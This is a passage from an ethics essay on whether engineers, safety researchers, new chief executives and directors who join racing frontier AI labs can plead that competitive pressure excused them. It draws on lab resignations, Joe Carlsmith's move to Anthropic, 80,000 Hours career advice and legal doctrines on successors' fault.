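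Other departures followed. In October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years. He wrote that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. These few resignations show that people in very different jobs could leave, but they cannot show that leaving was the right choice for everybody, since most employees stayed.

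### Commercial pressure is not a threat of violence

A recruit can expect deadlines, disappointed managers and perhaps losing her job, but not violence, so the rule applies to her only by analogy.

If a man who freely joins a violent gang can lose the excuse of a death threat, it seems reasonable that an engineer who freely joins a racing lab could lose the much weaker excuse of a tight schedule. But joining people who are known to be violent is reckless in itself, while joining a company with competitors is ordinary, so a recruit's fault is usually smaller than a gang member's, even when she foresaw the pressure just as clearly. The law helps us identify which facts about a recruit matter, but not how much to blame her.

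### A lab is a lawful business

If *Ali* is right, taking a legal job with a company that pays its taxes is not enough to preserve a recruit's excuse.

Lawfulness does have some moral weight. People cannot investigate every employer, and they often reasonably assume that the government would have stopped an industry that was intolerably dangerous. But that assumption is only as reliable as the government's checks, and The Straits Times notes that no American federal law regulates AI models. When the heads of an industry are asking for government action, a recruit cannot infer from its absence that someone has checked and found nothing wrong.

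A tobacco company is a closer comparison to a racing lab than a gang is. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. A chemist who joined a cigarette company in 1970 to make its products more appealing broke no law. If he had later said that competition from other brands left him no choice, few people would have accepted that excuse, because he had known what the business was when he applied.

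### What it costs to resign

The hardest objection for the test to answer is that it may be unnecessary. An engineer who can resign and find another good job within weeks isn't really compelled, so her plea of compulsion fails whether or not she was at fault for joining.

This is right about most engineers. To see how far it goes, we have to look at what resignation would cost them.

Unvested shares are the weakest reason for staying. On the earlier figures, an engineer who left Thornbury could still earn $400,000 a year elsewhere. The prospect of losing the difference may explain why she stays, but it doesn't compel her to stay any more than the prospect of a bonus would. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company's shares became worthless. One candidate said they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked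 the answer. An engineer who was asked this question can hardly say later that she never considered losing the money.

Restrictions on criticism are more troubling. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Such a threat makes it harder to leave and speak openly, but an employee could still leave with her shares if she agreed to keep quiet, so it does not excuse her for continuing to work. It does more to excuse later recruits, because when former employees cannot describe what they saw, a reasonable recruit knows less about the lab and would foresee less.

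A visa can make it very hard to resign. An engineer who works in the United States on an H-1B, the usual work visa for graduates in specialised jobs, normally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If her husband works nearby and her children are at school, resigning could mean uprooting the whole family. Many employers would gladly sponsor an AI engineer, so the risk is often smaller than it looks, but it may be real when few companies are hiring or for someone with a narrower speciality.

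Prior fault matters in cases like this. Suppose two engineers face the same 60 days. The first came to her lab in 2016, when it was publishing research papers, and has since built a life around the job. The second arrived in the autumn of 2026, after reading about the Hugging Face attack, and knew that her right to stay in the country would depend on a racing lab. If neither can leave before the next training run, the first has some excuse for working a few more months while she looks for another sponsor. The second has a much weaker excuse because she knowingly accepted that dependence. Neither could rely on her excuse for long, because a visa problem that is urgent in March should have prompted a job search by June.

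### The engineer at Thornbury

The engineer who joined Thornbury straight from her doctorate was free to go elsewhere, and she knew that the company was racing. By 2026, a reasonable recruit would have expected a racing lab to ask her to train a model despite the safety staff's worries, because two rivals had something similar. If the training run is wrong, she was at fault for joining, and she also can't claim that she had no choice about taking part, because she can leave.

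How serious that fault is depends partly on when she accepted the job. If she accepted in January, before Anthropic dropped its promise and before the summer's attacks, she might fairly say that she expected the industry to show more restraint, but not if she accepted in September or later. Her purpose also matters, and unlike Alexander's Frank, she did not go looking for an excuse. At worst she didn't take the risk seriously enough, at the age when people are most easily impressed by a famous employer.

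She also has no say over what Thornbury trains, so she deserves far less blame than the people who can cancel the run. But writing the training code is part of the run, and she still controls her own work. If she learns in her second month that the safety staff object, asks her manager about it, is told that rivals are close, and gives notice, she will have made a poor choice of first job and corrected it quickly. If she stays to finish the run, she is choosing to help, even though Thornbury would have managed without her.

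## Does joining to make a lab safer change the answer?

Thornbury's engineer took her job because it was a good one. Other people join racing labs because they think the labs are dangerous and hope to make them less so. They usually know more about the pressure than she did, so if blame depended only on what a recruit could foresee, they would be more to blame than she is. That seems wrong, at least if they do reduce the danger.

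### Why Carlsmith went to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay about leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, for Anthropic. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave.

He thinks this technology has a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic, his new employer, could well play an important part in that. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to get weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time.

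He doesn't think that medical or economic benefits currently justify the risk either. He writes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. His defence of Anthropic therefore depends on the race excuse. He warns in a footnote that people can abuse this excuse, for instance by adding that they want to be part of the action.

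His argument for taking the job then goes roughly as follows:

1. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as studying safety on the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
2. This good probably outweighs the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, so the company is probably good for the world on balance.
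3. Even if the company is bad for the world, working there can still be right for someone whose own work does enough good.

Carlsmith is less sure of the second step than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he points out that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be strengthening a government institute or an independent research group.

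The third step matters most for later joiners, because it separates the employee's case from the company's. In a footnote, he says that to a first approximation an employee pushes the institution further in the direction it is already going. Someone who joins a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm. He thinks a person's own work can sometimes outweigh this harm, after allowing for bias and uncertainty, but that taking part might still be wrong.

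On that last point he mostly relies on intuition. He knows people who work on safety at labs, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, and it seems to him that they are right to be there. This is the weakest part of the essay, because people tend to think well of colleagues they know, and someone about to take a similar job has reason to want the intuition to be correct.

He questions more closely whether the job itself would help, since most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He gives this objection some weight, but replies that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly designed, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurred in ways that matter. He also thinks he is especially well suited to the work.

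### Is he asking to be excused?

Carlsmith chose to leave a job he loved because he thought he could do more good elsewhere. He offers that as a justification and does not claim that he had no choice. The voluntary association rule removes only the excuse of pressure, so it does not affect his justification.

The founders' prior fault also cannot defeat Carlsmith's justification. Under Robinson's approach, even the founders could keep theirs, and Carlsmith is more like the neighbour who arrives with a torch after the fire has started.

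But the neighbour's justification depends on his being right about the consequences. If burning the field was not the better course, he can claim at most that he made a reasonable mistake. Similarly, a recruit who takes a harmful job without checking whether his safety work would achieve anything incurs fresh fault for not checking, however sincere he is.

Carlsmith's justification also has to hold for as long as he stays. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial momentum. Three months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He could hardly claim to be surprised, since he had already been wary of arguments that relied on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple it.

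Readers asked him what would have to happen before Anthropic should stop. His future colleague Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, had answered a similar question by saying he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, Karnofsky said, it would depend on what a pause could achieve politically. An employee who accepts this answer has a clear reason to leave if the signs are concrete, but can always find a reason to stay in the many cases where they are unclear.

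Karnofsky also weakens the company's plea. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. Carlsmith likewise thinks some developers would keep racing whatever anyone else did. He sees this as a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, since that would not persuade them to stop too. But developers who race because they want to cannot plead that others are forcing them.

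### Critics of safety work inside the labs

The standard criticism is that safety work speeds up AI development by making AI more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it largely to make models behave better, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell, and the sales brought in money for bigger models.

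Ben Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, discussed this example in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He accepted that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but said that a world without any safety research would also be frightening. He judges the research by whether its benefits outweigh the harm, and he thought that they would not for someone who believed advanced AI was impossible to control.

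Another criticism is that safety staff make a lab look more responsible than it is. A regulator who sees respected researchers at Thornbury may assume that they can stop a dangerous training run. Carlsmith admits that his move could lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and he wrote the essay partly to prevent that. He arranged to write about AI without the company's approval, though he still needs it to write about his work there. His writing helps prevent misplaced trust among his readers, but far more people will know only that a well-known critic of AI now works for an AI company.

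Critics also doubt that insiders will raise the alarm when needed. Junior staff may never see the most worrying evidence. Employees who speak publicly can probably do so only once before the company moves them away from sensitive work, so they have a reason to keep waiting for clearer proof. A safety researcher can spend years preparing for a decisive moment and then fail to recognise it.

A more fundamental objection is that good and harm should not be weighed against each other at all. In one online debate about Anthropic, a critic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of plans like Anthropic's replied that a surgeon may attempt a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critic answered that the surgeon needs the patient's consent.

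The point about consent is a good one, since the public has never agreed to the operation. Carlsmith himself thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone alive. But the comparison to murder is misleading, because nobody at Anthropic is trying to kill anyone. The objection applies most directly to the people who train the models. A safety researcher might be more like a nurse who disapproves of the operation but monitors the patient's breathing. If the surgeon could not operate without her, though, she would have to consider whether her help made the operation possible.

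### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its main guidance on lab jobs is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), where its recommendation is "it's complicated".

The charity divides lab jobs by their main effect. It thinks some are among the best available for reducing the risk, including safety research, some policy work, and protecting models from theft. These can be worth doing even if the company as a whole makes things more dangerous, which is close to Carlsmith's third step. But it believes most lab jobs mainly speed up AI, including jobs in sales, fundraising and human resources as well as in training larger models. It advises people to avoid these unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping them succeed. Thornbury's engineer, who writes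 training code, would be in this group.

Parts of this advice are out of date. 80,000 Hours cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy in 2024 as an example of a careful company leading the others, but Anthropic has since removed the policy's most important promise. The charity also discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and it is often critical of the labs, but someone who relies on it to justify taking a job at Anthropic should know about them.

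80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) announced that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because advanced AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The charity's *What should you do next?* tells people who already work at frontier labs that they have rare influence, which may soon disappear. Its examples include staff who questioned OpenAI's political activities from inside, and former staff who took what they knew to a government institute or a forecasting group. The urgency of the problem is a reason to work on it, but does not by itself favour doing so at a lab.

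Todd was more sceptical about people's motives. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it is very convenient to conclude that your most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well. He wanted anyone who reached that conclusion to have a concrete plan and a reason it had to happen inside a lab. He also said that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety had left.

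### What if someone else would take the job?

Many people in harmful jobs say that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. One reader makes this argument in the comments under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online post that urges lab staff to resign. The reader says a replacement would be almost as good at building AI and would care far less about the danger, so it would be better to stay and be ready for the day when staff can persuade their employers to pause.

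80,000 Hours considers it a weak argument that someone else would take the job anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so that person will probably get more done than the runner-up would have, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. The labs also pay so much and hire so fast that they are probably short of good people, in which case each recruit adds to the total number of staff.

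The effect of taking a safety job depends heavily on who would otherwise take it, as an example with invented numbers shows. One point is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Suppose Thornbury offers a job to a safety researcher. If he accepted, he would add 4 points of risk, because better-behaved models sell faster, and remove 10. If he declined, a weaker researcher would add 4 and remove 7.

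| Who takes the job | Effect of his work | Effect of the replacement's work | Difference he makes by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, and nobody else would take the job | 4 − 10 = −6 | none | −6 |
| Safety researcher, with a weaker replacement | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 7 = −3 | −3 |
| Safety researcher whose work speeds Thornbury up more | 8 − 10 = −2 | 4 − 7 = −3 | +1 |
| Worried training engineer, with a careless replacement | 10 − 3 = +7 | 9 − 0 = +9 | −2 |

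A negative number in the last column means that the world is safer because he joined. If the weaker replacement would otherwise have taken the job, the number becomes positive once the safety researcher adds more than 7 points of risk through speed. At 8 points, his own work still removes more risk than it adds, but the world would be safer if the replacement had taken the job.

His other options matter too. If he could have removed 5 points of risk at an independent research group, then joining Thornbury, where he removes only 3 more than his replacement would, leaves risk 2 points higher. Carlsmith says that much of his own uncertainty is about this, and that if he left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere.

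The training engineer's case is the most troubling, because his work makes a catastrophe more likely, yet he can still truthfully say that the world is safer with him in the job. If we reject the race excuse from companies that build dangerous models, we need a reason to accept it from him. 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case against causing harm yourself, even if it would happen anyway. Kutz holds the airmen who bombed Dresden accountable, although they were also replaceable.

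The safety researcher has a stronger case because his work is good on balance, even without comparing him to a replacement. A fair rule might therefore let a recruit claim to be making a lab safer only if his own work reduces the danger and he reduces it more by joining than by doing something else. The engineer would fail the first condition, although he could argue that it is strange to follow a rule that makes the world more dangerous.

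Nobody can measure these quantities. If the researcher expects to remove 10 points but removes only 7, the benefit of choosing him over the other candidate disappears. People easily overrate their own work by that much. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, one of the senior Anthropic researchers who stayed, said the field has only methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, which suggests that a safety researcher may remove only a small amount.

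### Agreeing about the danger and staying

When Jacob Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but kept his own job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives the fullest version of Hubinger's reply. He also wrote in it that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

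In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than his resignation. The Next Web was more sympathetic, and described a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. It also cautioned that Hubinger's figure of more than ten per cent was a personal guess, and that some serious researchers put the risk at practically zero.

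The outlet's quotations from Hubinger do not explain why he stays. The explanation about a trap is the outlet's own, and it sounds like an excuse. "Trying its best" also sounds like an excuse, and it is a poor defence because the company could try something else. A bus company whose brakes fail on one journey in ten is not excused because its mechanics work hard.

Hubinger's personal position is much stronger than the company's, because he leads the team whose job is to find the solution that Anthropic lacks. If Anthropic is going to build AI anyway, he should probably stay, and he should be no less honest about the missing solution. His reply also answers the worry about false reassurance, at least in his own case, because anyone who read it would trust Anthropic's safety plans less. But having written it, he could not later claim to have misunderstood what was at stake if his team's work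 turned out mainly to make Claude easier to sell.

### Should safety staff own shares?

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and Carlsmith expected to accept his. He planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he resigned or the shares lost value. He admitted that the shares could still distort his incentives.

One reader found this too relaxed. Someone who helps to decide how Claude should behave might one day have to say that training or releasing it any further is unsafe, and should not lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. But he thought the amount was too large to turn down casually, citing the money he could give away and his own freedom, security and family. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

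Another Anthropic employee said that when he argued for things that would cost the company money, he practically never thought about his shares. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed in general, but he thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider biased him far more than money did. He may be right, but those biases hardly justify adding a financial one. They are a reason for safety staff to keep friends outside the company, as 80,000 Hours advises.

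Giving the shares away helps less than it seems to. If a researcher has promised half of his shares to a charity that he thinks will save thousands of lives, he still wants the price to rise, and now he has an unselfish reason to. He might approve a risky model to fund malaria nets even if he would be ashamed to do it for a bigger house.

Paying safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares would reduce the conflict of interest. Carlsmith considered something like this in the discussion that followed his essay, but he warned against just expecting them to refuse their shares, because they would then earn much less than colleagues who make the models more powerful. Researchers who care about both money and safety might choose that work instead. Shares can also be useful inside a company, because a colleague who argues for delay is more convincing if the delay will cost her money too.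 The public can't judge her this way, and is better served by people who have nothing to gain. Mills reports that Coxon made this point about himself, saying that he no longer stood to benefit from Anthropic's valuation.

Financial rewards don't make a justified job unjustified. Lifeguards, for example, are paid to save lives. Shares still matter because the safety researcher's defence depends on a judgement that others can't easily check, and the shares give him a financial incentive to get it wrong.

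### The rescuer's plea

In *Baker v T E Hopkins & Son* (1959), an English court considered the case of a doctor who had knowingly entered a danger that other people had made. Fumes from a company's petrol-driven pump had overcome two workmen at the bottom of a well. The doctor climbed down to help them, although people at the scene urged him to wait for the fire brigade, and all three men died. When his family sued, the company argued that he had accepted the risk voluntarily, but the judges rejected this. If rescuers lost their legal protection by choosing to help, the person who caused the danger would benefit from their courage.

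A similar argument counts against blaming people who join a lab to make it safer. If joining left them with no defence, conscientious people would stay out, and labs would fill their safety teams with people who had never worried about safety. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that he would be frightened if nobody at the leading companies cared about the risks.

But the doctor risked only his own life, and he did not work for the company. A lab's safety researcher is more like a doctor whom the company pays and whose presence reassures the workmen enough that they keep going down the well. If good intentions were enough to clear the researcher, nearly everyone at a racing lab could claim to be a rescuer. The same rule would clear Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over safety.

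The better rule lets the safety researcher keep his justification for work that a reasonable outsider would expect to reduce the danger, and treats him like any other recruit for everything else. Suppose Thornbury asks him to spend a month getting a delayed model ready to launch because a rival has just released one. He foresaw that kind of pressure when he joined, so if the launch is wrong, he cannot use the pressure as an excuse, and the good he does in the other eleven months does not justify his work on the launch.

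An outsider would also want to know what would make Carlsmith leave. Todd suggests writing this down in advance and telling friends who will hold you to it, because standards slip gradually. Carlsmith publicly did part of this. He said he would treat being prevented from writing what he wanted as a strong reason to leave, and that if joining turned out to be a mistake, he hoped to admit it and go. He did not say what evidence would convince him that joining had been a mistake.

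## Does a new chief executive or director inherit the loss of the excuse?

A safety researcher at Thornbury can refuse to help with a rushed launch, but the company can launch without him. The chief executive can call the launch off. He worked in shipping until 2026 and had no part in founding Thornbury, yet he tells journalists that "we had no choice", and that "we" includes the founders. American courts have often dealt with a similar situation, in which an honest outsider takes charge of a company after its managers have done wrong. The company's opponents cite the old managers' conduct against him, and judges have disagreed about whether the law allows this.

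### The bank that sued its lawyers

In 1983 Ranbir Sahni and Lester Day bought American Diversified Savings Bank. They used its insured deposits, which had reached $958 million by the end of 1985, to buy and develop property. They also falsified the bank's accounts by overstating its assets and arranging sham sales to create profits. In September 1985 the bank hired a law firm, O'Melveny & Myers, to help write two documents inviting investors into property deals. The bank's former auditor had already warned regulators that the bank was worth less than nothing. While preparing one of the documents, the lawyers never spoke to that auditor, its successor or the regulators.

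In February 1986 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures American bank deposits, took over the insolvent bank. It offered the investors their money back and later sued the law firm for negligence. The firm argued that the officers' fraud was the bank's own fraud, and that the FDIC had taken on the bank's legal position. On this argument, the bank could not sue its lawyers for failing to notice its own fraud, so the FDIC could not sue them either.

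Judge Poole (1992), in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. O'Melveny & Meyers*, rejected this for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court. He held that the fraud was not the bank's own, because the officers had acted against the bank and ruined it. Even if the bank could not have sued, he thought the FDIC could, because a receiver (someone whom a court or regulator puts in charge of a failed company) "is thrust into" the company's shoes rather than choosing to step into them. The FDIC took no part in the fraud and had no chance to put things right before it took over. An ordinary buyer, by contrast, can inspect a bank's problems and pay less for it, so that the bank bears the cost of its own wrong.

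In 1994 the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to decide the point under California law instead of federal law. In the unsigned opinion *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. O'Melveny & Myers* (1995), the judges found this a closer question but reached the same result. They added that when one side loses a claim or a defence because of misconduct, the other side gets a windfall. Here a law firm that may have been negligent would pay nothing. The judges thought such a windfall acceptable if the wrongdoer bears the loss, but not if his innocent creditors do.

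### Innocent trustees who lost

Courts have mostly held that a bankruptcy trustee, who collects a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors, inherits the company's fault despite being a newcomer. They apply the rule of in pari delicto, Latin for "in equal fault", which stops a person who took part in wrongdoing from recovering damages for it.

In *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors v. R.F. Lafferty & Co.* (2001), the Shapiro family had allegedly used two companies to run a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. After the companies went bankrupt, a committee of creditors with a trustee's powers sued professionals who had allegedly helped. The committee pointed out that the Shapiros were gone and that only innocent creditors would gain. The Third Circuit held that it could not consider this. Under the bankruptcy statute, a trustee receives the company's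 rights as they stood when the bankruptcy began, and the Shapiros' fraud still counted against the company then. The majority distinguished *O'Melveny* because this statute does not govern receivers.

In *Grassmueck v. The American Shorthorn Association*, Judge Colloton (2005) applied the same rule for the Eighth Circuit. Walter Hoyt had sold investors more cattle than he owned. The third trustee sued the breeders' association for carelessly certifying animals as purebred. He lost because Hoyt had dominated the investors' partnerships so completely that his fraud counted as theirs.

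Douglas Kelley's case is the most revealing because he was both a receiver and a bankruptcy trustee. When Thomas Petters's multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008, a court made Kelley receiver of one of Petters's companies. Five days later he put the company into bankruptcy, and the bankruptcy court made him its trustee. A jury later awarded him more than $500 million against a bank for helping the scheme. In *Kelley v. BMO Harris Bank National Association*, Judge Colloton (2024) reversed the award. He was willing to assume that Kelley could have sued as receiver, but held that he could not sue as trustee. Kelley argued that the receivership had "cleansed" the company. Colloton answered that it had changed only the management, and that the company itself "remained a wrongdoer".

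Kelley lost because the claim belonged to the company, so the company's past misconduct counted against him. Nobody suggested that his own character had worsened during those five days. Colloton quoted an earlier decision about Bernard Madoff's firm, which held that a trustee is subject to the firm's misconduct because, "innocent as he may be, he acts as the debtor's representative".

*Lafferty* is a weaker guide to fairness than it looks, because the majority relied heavily on the wording of a statute. It followed a Tenth Circuit decision whose judges had conceded that freeing the innocent successor might be better policy. Judge Cowen, dissenting, called the result a "pointless technicality" and preferred Judge Richard Posner's view, in a receivership case, that the objection "loses its sting" once the wrongdoer has been removed. Receivers do not always win either, as the title of Brissenden's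 *In Pari Delicto Doctrine May Bar Receiver's Third-Party Claims* (2005) indicates. But judges who have felt free to consider fairness have often sided with the innocent newcomer.

### Whose excuse is it?

In all these cases, the judges had to decide who could sue and who would bear a financial loss. A court that stops a trustee from suing does not blame him for anything, and the FDIC did not need an excuse because it had done nothing wrong. So we cannot use these cases to decide whether Thornbury's new chief executive is to blame for a training run, but they do help with the narrower question of whose record counts when he speaks.

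When he says that Thornbury had no choice, he is in the same position as Kelley was as trustee. He is making the excuse on the company's behalf, so a critic can answer it by pointing to what the company did in 2021. His own clean record does not restore the excuse, because otherwise any lab could recover its excuse by hiring an outsider. Only a change in how Thornbury decides what to build, of the kind Diamantis describes, could restore it.

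The argument about windfalls supports the same conclusion. In *O'Melveny*, letting the FDIC sue helped the victims. If new management restored Thornbury's excuse, its shareholders would benefit, and they may well include the founders. If they do, Posner's reason for forgiving a company, that the wrongdoer no longer stands to gain, would not apply.

The chief executive himself, by contrast, had nothing to do with what happened in 2021 and can say so. But he accepted the job, so he cannot claim that anyone forced him to take the founders' place. He is more like a buyer who inspects a bank before paying for it. Buying the bank doesn't make that buyer a swindler, but he gets a bank with a known defect, and the court would object that he could have bargained over it.

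A new chief executive can also refuse the job unless the directors agree in writing to let him postpone a training run. He will probably never have more influence over them than in the week before he signs. If he doesn't ask and later fails to postpone a run, saying that the directors would have dismissed him is a poor excuse.

### Emmett Shear's three days

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, became interim chief executive of OpenAI on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Sam Altman. He was an unusual choice for a lab in the AI race because, according to Vice, he had said that September that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2.

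Emmett Shear had a few hours to consider the offer to become OpenAI's interim chief executive. In his announcement, reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), he said he had checked why the board removed Altman and learned that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety. He promised an independent investigation within 30 days, as well as talks with staff, investors and customers, and a reformed management team. He said he would push for governance changes if necessary, but warned that real progress might take more than a month.

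So Shear did bargain before he accepted, but for the opposite of what his earlier views would suggest. He wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. A company can sell the models it already has while training the next one more slowly, so a critic would go too far in saying that Shear adopted the race on his first day. But the commitment to selling was his own, and if he had stayed and hurried a launch for commercial reasons, he could not have blamed the founders for all of it.

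Shear never had the chance. At least 600 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board quit and reinstated Altman, according to the South China Morning Post. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* says Shear also threatened to leave if the board did not explain what was going on. By the night of 21 November, Altman was set to return. Shear had served about 72 hours by his own count, or 55 hours and 32 minutes by Gizmodo's.

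Holding Shear answerable for OpenAI's pace would be absurd. The staff revolt was about Altman, not speed, but it shows that a chief executive's power to stop work depends on employees who can quit. If Shear had ordered a slowdown that week, much of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which had offered Altman a new AI unit, and continued the work there.

### When does a newcomer adopt the race?

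English property law has a useful test for people who take over a danger that someone else created. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a trespasser laid a drain along a ditch on the defendants' land, and the defendants later used it. A badly placed grate let the drain clog with leaves, and in a heavy storm the water flooded the neighbour's property. The House of Lords held the defendants liable although they had not laid the drain, according to *Occupier Responsible for Nuisance in adopting it*.

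An occupier can become liable by continuing the danger or by adopting it. He continues it if he knows or should know about it and fails to take reasonable steps to end it "though with ample time to do so", as Viscount Maughan put it in a passage quoted in *Octavia Hill Housing Trust v Brumby*. He adopts it by making use of it. In a later drainage case reported by Estates Gazette, the court added that he must have been able to foresee the damage.

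This fits a new chief executive well. He continues the race if he has had time to change Thornbury's pace and doesn't. He adopts it as soon as he uses it for his own purposes, which he could do on his first day. For example, he might tell investors in his second week that Thornbury will stay ahead and ask them for money on that basis.

Neither makes him a founder. The defendants in *Sedleigh-Denfield* were liable for the flood but not for the trespass. The rule in agency law that someone who approves an act done in his name is responsible for it from the beginning does not apply to him, because in 2021 the founders were not acting in the name of a shipping executive they had never met.

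Adoption does change his later position. Suppose he commits Thornbury in March to staying ahead, its rivals speed up in response, and in September he cuts short a safety test because they are close. He created part of the September pressure himself, so he has lost some of his excuse as the founders lost theirs, through his own prior fault.

How much time is ample depends on what he would have to undo. Thornbury has probably signed contracts for computer chips, hired hundreds of people and promised its investors rapid growth. Nobody could unwind all that in a month, and a year might be reasonable. But the dangerous training run has not started, and he needs no time to refrain from starting it. A newcomer's grace period should therefore cover what the company is already doing when he arrives, but not new decisions that need his approval.

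He also needs less time if he knew about the problem before he joined. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that labs could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Mink in the newsletter The Rundown. A chief executive who joins after that can fairly ask for a few months to learn how Thornbury works, but not to find out whether the danger is serious.

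### The board that replaced a board

Directors usually arrive one at a time, but at OpenAI almost the whole board changed at once. The agreement that brought Altman back also created a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Fortune (2023) reported that only D'Angelo had belonged to the board that dismissed Altman.

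It is doubtful that the new directors took over a cautious board and restored the race, since Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Taylor and Summers did not inherit the decision to bring Altman back. His return was part of the arrangement under which they joined, so if it was a mistake, they personally share the fault.

Their record gives some idea of how quickly a new board can examine an old one's decisions. They had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed board members and staff, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Heath in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI's board after investigation into sudden firing*. It reached that conclusion in March 2024, less than four months after the new board took over. In May 2024 the board set up a safety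 committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. By September the committee had the power to delay a launch.

So three or four months is enough for directors to investigate a serious matter, and ten months was enough at OpenAI to create a power to stop releases. A director who joined in November 2023 could reasonably have said at Christmas that she was still finding out how the company decided what to release, but she could hardly have said so a year later.

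### What the law asks of directors

A director has more power than an engineer and less than a chief executive. The directors can act together to dismiss the chief executive or forbid a training run, but an individual director has only a vote and the right to ask questions.

A new chief executive or director's legal duties begin when she takes office. For example, Delaware, where most large American companies register, holds directors liable for an unlawful dividend if they were in office when the company paid it. A director who was absent or voted against the dividend can avoid liability by having her dissent recorded in the minutes. A director who joins the following year isn't liable for it.

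But she cannot ignore what she finds. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety, a basic concern for a company that makes only ice cream. A director at an AI lab who has no way of hearing from its safety staff is in a similar position, and she can ask for such a system at her first meeting, no matter who failed to provide it before.

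Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial arm, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh the public purpose alongside profit, but this duty is hard to enforce in court. A director generally meets it if her decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject, and members of the public cannot sue her over how she balances the two. Still, the duty seriously weakens the common excuse that the law forced her to put profit before safety.

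OpenAI's directors have even less room. The company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 that they may consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. A director could still argue that a pause would leave the lead to somebody more dangerous, because that is a claim about the mission, but she could not vote for a risky launch to stop a rival from taking OpenAI's customers.

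The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's board. It chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software firm Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither was a director when Anthropic published its promise to pause in 2023. But the policy that contained the promise required the board to approve any change, so the directors in office in February 2026 were responsible for the decision to drop it. If the decision was wrong, the directors who supported it committed a new fault, even though other people had made the promise.

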